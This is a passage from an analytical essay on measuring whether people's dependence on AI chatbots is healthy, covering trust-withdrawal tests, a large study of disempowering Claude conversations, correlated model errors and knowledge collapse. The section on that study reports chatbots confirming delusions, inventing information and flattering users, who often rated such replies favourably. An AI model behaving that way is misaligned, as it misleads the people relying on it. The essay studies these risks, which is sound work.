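For the last indicator, the tester gives ordinary users a false answer and asks them to find someone responsible for it. A user succeeds only if she identifies a person or office with the authority to act, not just the company's name, and receives a reply that addresses the error. The test should cover each way people reach the system, because responsibility may be unclear in some of them. For example, a patient who uses a chatbot inside a pharmacy's app may not know whether to complain to the pharmacy or to the company that built the model, and each may send her to the other.

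## Measuring whether people still control whom they trust

A patient who learns that a chatbot gave her a false answer might change whom she believes, going back to the pharmacist for questions about medicines but still asking the chatbot for recipes. Another patient might learn the same thing and carry on as before. Their chat histories up to that point could have been identical, so ordinary use may reveal very little about whether people control whom they trust. To measure that control, a tester has to give people a good reason to trust a source less and see what they do.

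### Four reasons to stop deferring

Researchers can build a test from each of the four situations in which Lange says a user should withhold or reconsider deference. Participants decide what an invented patient should do, so nobody acts on a bad answer. A participant counts as deferring if she would act on the chatbot's answer without checking it elsewhere.

| Situation | What the tester does | Comparison |
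|---|---|---|
| Outside the tested field | Says that the chatbot has passed tests on adult doses, then asks about a newborn | Asks about another adult |
| Evidence of bias | Shows an audit in which the chatbot favoured one manufacturer | Shows an audit that found no bias |
| Competent dissent | Has a pharmacist disagree with the answer | Has a stranger with no training disagree |
| A fact the system lacked | Reveals after the answer that the patient has kidney disease | Reveals that she has moved house |

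The comparisons are necessary because some people become warier whenever anything changes. Suppose 88 per cent of participants defer when the question changes to one about another adult, and 55 per cent when it changes to one about a newborn. The difference of 33 percentage points measures their response to leaving the field in which the AI was tested. If deference fell to 55 per cent in both cases, that response would be zero, and the participants would only be showing a general wariness of change.

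Someone who controls whom she trusts, about what and for how long should lower her trust mainly where the evidence applies and restore it when the evidence no longer holds, so a bigger fall in trust isn't always better. For example, an audit showing that a chatbot is biased towards one manufacturer is a reason to doubt its advice about that company's drugs, but not its advice about opening hours. The tester should therefore also ask about subjects the bias doesn't affect. Later, the tester should announce that the developer has fixed the fault and independent testers have confirmed it, then measure trust again.

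Lange distinguishes evidence against a claim from evidence that undermines the source. The pharmacist's disagreement is evidence against the claim and offers another answer, while the audit only undermines the source. A participant might readily switch to another answer when offered one but otherwise keep believing a discredited chatbot, so a tester shouldn't average the four results into one score. In the dissent test, someone who believes whoever spoke last would also appear to respond well. Having the pharmacist speak before the chatbot in half the trials would reveal this.

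When the question left out the kidney disease, asking the chatbot again with that fact included is a good response, and the tester should count it as one.

These tests show what people do with a warning once they have it, but not whether they would come across one. Lange worries that AI systems may increasingly shape what their users see. A month after a fault becomes public, a tester could ask regular users whether they have heard of it.

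### Whether she could go elsewhere

To control whom they trust, people also need other sources they can use. In an exit test, the tester asks users to answer a question they recently asked a chatbot, this time without using that chatbot. The tester records whether each user can name another source, whether she gets an answer from it, whether the answer is correct, and how much time and money she spends getting it.

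Suppose that 85 of 100 users can name a source other than the AI, but only 60 get an answer from one within a day. The 15 who can't name one may have forgotten, or never learned, where else to ask. The other 25 know where to ask but can't get an answer in time, perhaps because the pharmacy is closed or an appointment costs $150. These 25 may depend on the AI involuntarily, but their judgement could be good. Longer pharmacy hours would probably help them more than advice about critical thinking.

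Many users would name another chatbot as their alternative. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 312 of 408 ChatGPT users (76 per cent) in one part of the study also used another AI service more than once a month. They were paid online research participants, so they may be unusually familiar with such tools. Because two chatbots may share errors, the tester should report separately how many people have access to an independent alternative.

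### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study close to this subject. It comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with co-authors from ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. The researchers examined 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

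Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated three kinds of potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or invents information |
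| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly has the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

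The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Users who never came back to describe what happened would not appear in these figures.

Sharma and colleagues rated dependency separately from disempowerment, as a factor that might make disempowerment more likely. They rated it severe if a user could not function without the AI. About a quarter of the 3,850 conversations they analysed with moderate or severe dependency involved people whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Those people would probably do badly on an exit test.

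Users' ratings came from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which people had given a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs of distorted action received a smaller share than average, but low ratings are to be expected there because the classifier often identified those conversations by the user's regret. Using satisfaction to measure healthy dependence could therefore reward some of the conversations that most need attention.

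In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in how people used them, or in who left feedback.

### How far to trust those rates

To check Opus 4.5, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. That agreement is reasonable for finding broad patterns, but it can't establish a rate as low as 0.076 per cent, or about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated as severe one in 150 of the conversations that passed the first screening, those mistakes would account for about 735 of the 1,140. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error that rare. A separate check found errors in the other direction, with the screening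 step discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

Using Claude to judge conversations with Claude adds a problem that a larger check by the same method would not fix. If models from one developer share an idea of what counts as a reasonable reply, the judge may overlook flattery that an outsider would notice. Anthropic also has an interest in finding a low rate. However, it published unflattering results, and it released the full instructions to its classifiers so other developers can run the same analysis. Outsiders can't check the original conversations, because Anthropic keeps them private to protect its users. An independent auditor could measure how much the choice of judge affects the results by having human raters and another company's model assess a sample of the conversations.

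A more basic limit is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. A patient who replies "perfect, I'll do that" may phone her pharmacist a minute later. The study is useful evidence that some people defer heavily to AI, but it can't show whether they would stop if they had reason to.

### Logs that users donate

Researchers can also get conversations from the users themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses 155 transcripts from 130 users of Replika and Character.AI, two AI companion services. The researchers ran open models on their own computers, so no AI company received or judged the conversations. But they were studying emotional overreliance, which may differ a good deal from relying on answers about medicines.

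People who donate their logs may not be typical. Of the 303 people in the survey behind those transcripts, 167 agreed to donate, and 37 of these supplied only screenshots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that donors had used Character.AI for longer than non-donors, disclosed more about themselves to it, and were more often single. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not correct for differences they had not measured.

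Recording what people do outside the chat would fill a different gap. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants installed a browser extension that logged their actions both on the task page and in the chat. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording what users inspect, revise and verify after they delegate a task, instead of asking what they intend to delegate. It suggests that people who delegate widely and recover quickly from problems may exercise better oversight than people who delegate little and inspect nothing. That seems right, but the proposal is still a template, and the study behind it measured only intentions.

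A researcher could use donated logs of this kind to study how users respond when a developer announces a fault. Users who control their trust should check more answers on the affected subject in the following weeks, while their use for other subjects stays much the same.

### What questionnaires can show

It is much easier to ask people how dependent they are. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version*, list five questionnaires that draw largely on addiction research and include questions on topics such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. They object that someone who uses a chatbot heavily to save time and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness may get similar scores.

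The questionnaire they translated, LLM-D12, is meant to avoid this. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, developed it with 526 people in the UK. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 6, with six statements about dependence for tasks and decisions and six about the chatbot as a companion. Yankouskaya and colleagues say a high score need not mean anything is wrong. Tran and colleagues found the same two-part structure in their sample of 386 people in Spain. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version*, tested a translation with 387 regular users. Hossain (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, divides undergraduates' reliance more finely into strategic, instrumental, dependent and dialogic types.

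Validation of this sort mostly shows that answers to related statements correlate and that the groups of statements are distinct. It doesn't show that a high score means lost control. One LLM-D12 statement is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". Most people would presumably agree with that statement about their pharmacist. A patient might agree with it about a chatbot because she has lost faith in her own judgement, or because the chatbot answers pharmacology questions more accurately than she can, in which case her lower confidence is warranted.

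People may also be poor judges of themselves. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), so the true correlation could easily be zero. All three studies came from one research programme and concerned literacy, not dependence. Self-reports of reliance were more accurate in an experiment described earlier, though they were only moderately related to behaviour.

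Questionnaires remain the most direct way to learn about distress, loneliness or a feeling of having no alternative, which logs don't record reliably. A tester could also use them to ask people what would make them stop believing the chatbot about medicines, then compare their predictions with what they do when that situation arises.

### The person who defers on everything

A user might accept every answer a chatbot gives about medicines and still have chosen well. According to the track-record argument, she should defer if she knows from independent tests that the chatbot is far more accurate than she is, and not checking each answer saves her time. Nguyen describes a similar arrangement in his marriage. He reads the political news, his wife reads the environmental news, and each trusts the other to report anything important. He calls this delegational autonomy. The person gives up following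 the reasoning but keeps control of the arrangement and regulates it according to her own reasons. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference is not disempowering in itself.

A good choice can become a bad one while the person's behaviour stays the same. For example, a patient may keep using a chatbot after its developer dismisses the pharmacists who were checking its answers. Choosing the chatbot carefully once therefore gives her control only if she remains able to choose again.

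This requires only that she would stop if given a good reason. She doesn't have to keep the question open all the time, which would lose most of the benefit of deferring. Someone with severe health anxiety may resolve to ignore every alarming article because she knows that any of them would shake her trust. Even this requirement may seem too strict for her, but she could ask her doctor or her daughter to tell her when to stop using the chatbot. She could still revise her choice, although someone else would be watching for reasons to do so. A fair version of the four tests would let her consult that person.

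### Losing control and losing skill

Many worries about AI concern skill, meaning what people can do without help. The Turkish exam results were evidence about skill, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) links how people work with a chatbot to how well they later do alone. People can lose skill without losing control over whom they trust, and vice versa.

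| | Would stop deferring after a good warning | Would carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Can judge the answers unaided | A pharmacist who checks the affected answers herself | A pharmacist who could find the errors but approves every draft |
| Cannot judge them unaided | A patient who goes back to her pharmacist | A patient who keeps believing the chatbot |

A pharmacology test would pass both pharmacists, even the one who approves everything, and fail both patients, even the one who depends on a good source and would leave a bad one. The layperson Hardwig described in 1985, who relies on experts, would also fail, though that dependence didn't involve AI. A test taken without AI also can't show that AI took away a skill unless the person once had that skill or would otherwise have learned it.

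Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't consider this disempowering, because they think a lost skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Controlling whom you trust requires only fairly modest skills. A sailor who depends on GPS should notice when it shows her boat on dry land and have another way to find her position. The patient needs to recognise that a newborn can't be treated as a small adult, mention her kidney disease, and know how to reach a pharmacist. A tester can check these abilities without asking her to explain how one drug slows the breakdown of another.

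People whose job is to check the answers need to meet a higher standard. Lange worries that specialists who always defer to a system may lose the competence to challenge it when it fails. The patient's dependence may be warranted partly because a pharmacist can still find an error without help, so it is fair to require the pharmacist to pass an unaided test.

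## Adding up individual reliance: when a whole group is wrong together

The patient and all her neighbours could pass every test so far. Each might use a chatbot that independent testers had found accurate, respond sensibly to a warning about it, and know how to reach a pharmacist. But if they all use the same chatbot, one mistake can mislead every one of them, and comparing answers will only reassure them. This risk of being wrong together is collective fragility, and testing users one at a time can't detect it.

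### How good choices add up badly

Suppose 1,000 people answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each person is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Each person gets about 100 questions wrong, but about 900 people are right on any one question, so the majority is almost never wrong.

They then all switch to one AI system that is right 97 per cent of the time. Each person now gets 30 questions wrong instead of 100, so each has made a good choice. The group's total of wrong answers falls from 100,000 to 30,000. But everyone gets the same 30 questions wrong, so anyone who asks others about one of them will hear the same wrong answer.

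The majority can go wrong well before everyone has switched. Let s be the share of the group that uses the AI, and e the error rate of the others. When the AI is wrong, the share of the group that is wrong is

s + (1 − s) × e.

This is more than half if

s > (0.5 − e) ÷ (1 − e).

With e at 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent.

| Share using the AI | Average errors per person | Share of the group wrong when the AI is wrong | Questions the majority gets wrong |
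|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% | Almost none |
| 40% | 72 | 46% | Almost none |
| 50% | 65 | 55% | 30 |
| 100% | 30 | 100% | 30 |

Individual accuracy improves steadily down the table and gives no warning of the threshold.

The threshold is lower if the questions the AI gets wrong are also hard for people. If people who didn't use the AI got 30 per cent of those questions wrong, the majority would be wrong once 29 per cent of the group used it. The example also assumes that the AI gives everyone the same answer, which chatbots often don't. A chatbot that gave half its users a wrong answer on each of 60 questions would have the same average accuracy, but its users would disagree and might notice that something was wrong.

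### Why more sources may not help

A result published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet explains why the majority did so well at first. If every member of a group is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100 per cent accuracy. When each voter is right 90 per cent of the time, a vote among three people is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and a vote among five 99.1 per cent. Before the switch, a person could have matched the AI by polling three neighbours and beaten it by polling five.

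Condorcet's result fails when errors correlate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority vote then has a minimum error rate, however many voters join. In its model, a hidden score determines whether each voter is right, and part of that score is common to all of them. If p is each voter's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between two voters' scores, the minimum error rate satisfies

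z(minimum error rate) = z(1 − p) ÷ √ρ,

where z again converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For voters who are right 90 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 1 per cent when ρ is 0.3 and about 5 per cent when ρ is 0.6.

A simpler formula gives the number of independent sources that a group of correlated ones is worth. If n equally accurate sources each estimate a quantity, and r is now the correlation between any two sources' errors, the effective number of sources is

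n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n, while averaging correlated ones divides it only by this smaller number. When r is 0.3, 100 sources count as 3.26 independent ones, and adding more sources cannot raise this above 1 ÷ r, or 3.33. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes.

### How alike the errors of AI systems are

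A group could protect itself by using several chatbots if their mistakes were unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in one collection (33 per cent expected by chance) and 42 per cent in the other (13 per cent expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

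Chatbots can easily share mistakes more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and would attract people too. Still, knowing why two chatbots share a mistake doesn't help a user who gets the same answer from both.

The same paper simulates a job market to show the effect of such agreement. Twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent would have got none.

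More recent tests had similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.591, so by the formula above, 30 models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found, using a different method, that they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

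*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Part of that gap probably comes from giving weak models an equal vote. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but no way of counting votes could identify which model was right.

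Choosing among models' answers cannot produce a correct one when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading systems of mid-2026 to small ones. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Because this is a small number of cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) had earlier reported that all 37 models it tested failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions.

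Chen also proves that the usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three chatbots each get 4 of 8 questions wrong, and each pair has exactly 2 errors in common. All three might fail together on 2 questions or on none, with the same pairwise figures. In the mathematics test, a standard statistical model based on the pairs predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2 per cent of problems, less than half the rate Chen observed.

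### Similar answers to open questions

When a request has no single right answer, researchers can only measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. Responses to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

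Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that even pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did, so some of the original effect remained.

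Neither paper shows that people's answers would have been more varied. About 80 per cent of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. They dropped a small pilot with human writers because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Surveys that try to measure how independent people's opinions are may have the same problem, since respondents may use chatbots to answer.

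These results are weaker evidence of fragility than shared errors are, because people who all use the same metaphor have lost some variety but are not mistaken. The similarity matters more when people ask for advice, because a group that hears one kind of suggestion may never try the alternatives and find out whether they are better.

### Private answers and the shared stock

Dependence on AI answers may also reduce what a group knows. When a programmer posts a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, she gets help and the answer stays online for others. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get help faster, but nobody else can read the exchange.

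Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), cited in Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), found that questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite a similar finding for Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

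Kallel and El Louadi point out that the programmers' reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis instead of disappearing. But someone who wants to check an answer and can't see that reasoning is not much better off than if it had disappeared. Having fewer visitors also means that errors are corrected more slowly. If Wikipedia's readers find errors at a steady rate per visit, and visits fall by a quarter, an error that used to last 10 months will last about 13.

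According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the researcher Andrew Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. Acemoglu and colleagues have since built a mathematical model of how this could happen. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and specific knowledge of one's own case. Each makes the other more useful. For example, a patient's kidney test is little help in prescribing a drug unless somebody knows how kidney disease affects that drug.

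The same effort produces both knowledge about a specific case and shared knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case helps the patient and adds a little to what medicine knows, but she has no personal reason to consider the second benefit. AI advice about specific cases gives people less reason to make the effort, so they add less to shared knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi reduce the process to one line. If G is the stock of general knowledge, δ the share that goes out of date each year, e now people's effort, and λ the amount that a unit of effort adds, then next year's stock is

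(1 − δ) × G + λ × e.

Suppose a group's stock of shared knowledge is 100 units. Each year 5 per cent of it goes out of date and people's effort to learn adds 5 units, so the stock is stable. If AI answers halved that effort, the stock would shrink towards 50 units, but after ten years it would still be about 80. A one-year study would find better decisions and almost no loss of knowledge.

In the full model, a smaller stock of general knowledge makes effort less rewarding, so people try even less, which can shrink the stock further. If effort responds strongly enough and the AI's advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes. Welfare is then highest when the advice is accurate, but not too accurate. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, the best policy in the model is a temporary ban on AI systems that give such advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

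That would be a drastic step to base on a model whose most important number nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi note that the model's conclusion depends on how sharply people cut their effort as AI improves, and that professional duty or curiosity might keep them working. People might also spend the time they save on other work that adds to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model assumes AI cannot create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI generates useful data of its own. The trap remains as long as such data is an imperfect substitute for human effort, but some general knowledge survives even in the trap.

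In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that generations in the model never overlap. In real life, people who learned before AI can teach those who came after. This could greatly slow a collapse, but it would prevent one only if younger people kept learning enough to take over the teaching.

Rogers' paradox, an older puzzle from anthropology, suggests a less drastic remedy than a cap. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but as more people copy, fewer keep the knowledge up to date. Eventually, copying is no more beneficial than learning, and the population is no better off than if nobody could copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also learn from an AI system that tracks the population's average. The paradox persisted until people could override the AI by learning for themselves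 whenever a copied answer failed. A group can therefore rely widely on AI and still benefit if its members notice failures and act on them.

### Members who understand the reasons

Noticing a failure may require someone who understands the subject. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between beliefs that come from a reliable process and beliefs whose holder understands the reasons for them. A group needs both, because reliable processes pass knowledge along but, on Hila's account, only understanding produces it. An AI answer passes on information whose basis people have already worked out. The more reliable these answers become, the less reason anyone has to understand that basis, and if many people stop trying to understand it, the group has less support for its beliefs.

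Hila asks people to understand the reasons only within their own fields, and elsewhere to judge their sources consistently. This is less demanding than the ideal that Hardwig rejected, of a person who checks everything. The patient can meet Hila's standard without knowing any pharmacology, but her pharmacist can't. If every pharmacist defers to the same system, nobody will be left to recognise its mistakes.

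Hila's distinction between producing and passing on knowledge is disputable, because a system might reach a correct conclusion that nobody had worked out before. People would still need a way to tell that the conclusion was correct, so the argument for keeping experts who understand the subject doesn't depend on the distinction. Hila proposes norms for individuals who use AI, for institutions and, where necessary, in law.

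### When a common source makes a group better off

People's sources shared mistakes long before chatbots. Neighbours read the same newspaper, and pharmacists learned from the same textbooks. *RAG Collapse* (2026) notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results can narrow what the public reads even without AI. Suppose everyone in the worked example had started with the same textbook, which was right 90 per cent of the time. They would have been wrong together on 100 questions, and switching to the AI would have cut that to 30, leaving the group better off by every measure.

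Whether a common AI source weakens a group therefore depends on how closely the errors of the group's old sources were related. If voters are right 90 per cent of the time, the formula for the minimum error rate puts the break-even point at a correlation of about 0.46 between their hidden scores. Above that point, the majority will be wrong on more than 3 per cent of questions, however many people vote, and the single AI does better. A large enough majority beats the AI if the correlation is lower. Settling this for medicines or any other subject requires measuring how often the old sources were wrong together.

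Most personal decisions also don't involve a vote. The patient is asking about her own tablets, and a 3 per cent chance of error is better for her than 10 per cent. The group's loss matters when people decide something jointly, when many simultaneous errors do more damage than the same number spread out over time, or when a mistake persists because nobody disagrees with it.

There are still two reasons to expect AI to be a more fragile common source than the old ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues observe that search engines left users with several documents to compare, whereas a chatbot combines them into one answer. *RAG Collapse* adds that AI makes derivative articles much easier to produce, including articles that a person writes but whose substance came from a chatbot. AI-text detectors would not flag those.

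### Remedies for a shared source

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns that people who rely on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to gather and judge evidence in the same way. It also warns that agents could produce content that only appears to come from several independent sources. Some of the remedies it proposes address these risks.

A secure digital credential for each AI agent would identify its developer, its model version and the main data behind it. A patient could then learn that her pharmacy app and her search engine run on the same model, so their agreement means little. Models from different companies also share mistakes, so credentials would not reveal every case where agreement means little.

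Another is what the paper calls knowledge sanctuaries, protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries, universities and similar bodies maintain. These would provide an independent way to check AI answers. But if every chatbot drew on the same collection, an error in it would reach everyone, so a group would be safer with several collections that different people maintain. The paper does propose both local and global consortia. It also urges investment in librarians, editors, journalists and academics, which would help replenish the shared stock of knowledge.

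The paper proposes that developers publicly log important model updates and retract outputs that prove false. A retraction could warn people who share a mistake and would otherwise never hear it contradicted. The suggestion that a third AI agent could settle disagreements between two others is less convincing, because the third may make the same error as whichever one is wrong.

Theory gives some support for keeping specialised sources. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, 2026) models people who form opinions partly from one another and partly from an AI system trained on those opinions. Replacing several local or topic-specific systems with one global system made people's long-run beliefs worse on at least one subject. If a system updated too quickly on people's opinions, almost no way of weighting its training data reliably improved learning across settings. For open-ended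 requests, an easier option is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording, such as asking the model to avoid the most likely metaphor, made responses measurably more varied, though they did not test whether the responses were as good.

### Three indicators for a group

The simplest indicator is the share of questions that the largest source answers. A tester asks a sample of people where they got their latest answer on a subject, then traces each product to the model behind it. If a chatbot with a 30 per cent share and a pharmacy app with a 20 per cent share use the same model, they count as one source with a 50 per cent share. The tester needs separate figures for each subject, because people may rely on one system for medicines and many sources for local news.

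A low share is reassuring only if the other sources make different mistakes, so the next indicator is error correlation. The tester puts the same questions to all the main sources, including leaflets and pharmacists, and records which sources fail on each question. Following Chen, the tester should count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from pairs of sources. This takes a large test. If all the sources fail together on 1 per cent of questions, 300 questions will produce only about three joint failures.

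The tester can combine the two measurements by adding up, for each question, the shares of people who use the sources that got it wrong. The share of questions on which this total passes one half is an estimate of how often the majority is wrong. Suppose 35 per cent of people use one chatbot, 25 per cent use another and 40 per cent ask a pharmacist. Neither chatbot reaches the 44 per cent threshold from the worked example, but when both get a question wrong, at least 60 per cent of people get a wrong answer.

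The last indicator is the number of people who check answers independently. Suppose each checker has a one-in-ten chance of catching a given error, and the checkers work separately. The chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 per cent with 50 checkers and about 35 per cent with 10. The count should exclude a person who checks one chatbot by asking another that runs on the same model, and a pharmacist who approves every draft.

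Surveys will probably overstate this number, since people may report checks they seldom make. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many separate people reported each confirmed error before it was corrected. If the typical error once got 40 reports and now gets 5, even though use of the system has grown, then probably fewer people are checking or fewer know how to report errors to the developer.

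## Combining the measurements into a judgement

After measuring all five properties, a tester still has to decide whether the dependence is healthy. One group may be good at spotting errors but have nobody to report them to. Another may rely on a single source that corrects its mistakes within a day. To judge such cases, the tester has to know what to compare the results with and which weaknesses matter.

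### From measurements to a profile

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the population, the field and the stakes. "Patients of one surgery asking about drug interactions, where a mistake can injure someone" is specific enough. "People who use chatbots" is not, because the same person may rely on one sensibly for recipes and badly for doses.
2. Choose one measurement for each property before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones.
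3. Take the same measurements, as far as possible, of whatever people used before.
4. Set a threshold for each measurement, also in advance.
5. Report a profile, which gives each result beside its threshold and its baseline, with the margin of error, the date and the version of the system.

The baseline matters because the same chatbot can leave a patient worse off if she used to phone her pharmacist, but better off if she used to guess. If the population contains many patients of both kinds, the tester should report results for the two groups separately.

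Thresholds should depend on how much harm an uncaught error would do. If a hospital will accept no more than 40 uncaught errors in 10,000 answers and its source makes 100, its staff and other checks must together catch at least 60. For a source of restaurant opening times, the tester could set a much looser limit.

### What an average hides

Averaging the five results into one score can hide a low score for one property, although a single score would be easy to publish and track over time. Suppose System A scores 90 out of 100 for four properties and 10 for recourse, while System B scores 70 for all five. System A would have the higher average, 74 compared with 70, despite its low score for recourse.

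| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by five) | 74 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the fifth root) | 58 | 70 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 70 |

By the ordinary average, System A is better, although its users can do almost nothing about a wrong answer. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, examine the same problem in measures of national wellbeing. They point out that an arithmetic mean assumes full substitutability, meaning that a surplus on one measure can make up for any deficit on another. A geometric mean penalises imbalance, but it still stays the same if one score halves and another doubles. They compared 13 methods and found that the choice of method significantly changed how countries ranked. No method met all nine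 conditions they thought a wellbeing index should satisfy.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011) warns that a variable's stated weight can differ from its real influence on a score. If every chatbot scored between 0 and 5 for recourse but between 20 and 90 for re-checkability, a ranking with equal weights would depend almost entirely on re-checkability. Statistical methods that derive weights from the data have a similar weakness, because they favour the variables that vary most and correlate with each other, which may not be the ones that matter most.

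Karnatak and colleagues therefore recommend a diagnostic profile for their own three conditions, with a separate threshold for each that depends on the risks, the users and the setting. A profile takes longer to read than a score, but a developer can see from it what to fix. If the public needs a short version, it could be "meets four of five thresholds, fails on recourse", which is almost as brief as a number.

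### When one property can stand in for another

Dependence can still be healthy when a property fails its threshold. Something else can make up for the weak property if the tester has measured it stopping the same errors before they do harm.

| Weakness | What can stand in for it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Users seldom spot errors | Other people check the answers first | They catch the errors users miss, and someone would notice if they stopped |
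| Users would ignore a good warning | A doctor, relative or employer who can stop the use | That person hears about faults and acts on them |
| Users cannot check an answer | A prompt refund | The loss is only money, and users do get it back |
| Everyone uses the same source | Users or separate checkers who reject its errors | They do not all miss the same errors |

Good error sensitivity can offset a shared source because people who reject a wrong answer are not misled by it. Suppose a share s of a group uses one system and accepts a share b of its wrong answers, while a share e of the others are wrong anyway. On a question with two options, the share of the group that is wrong when the system is wrong is

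s × b + (1 − s) × e.

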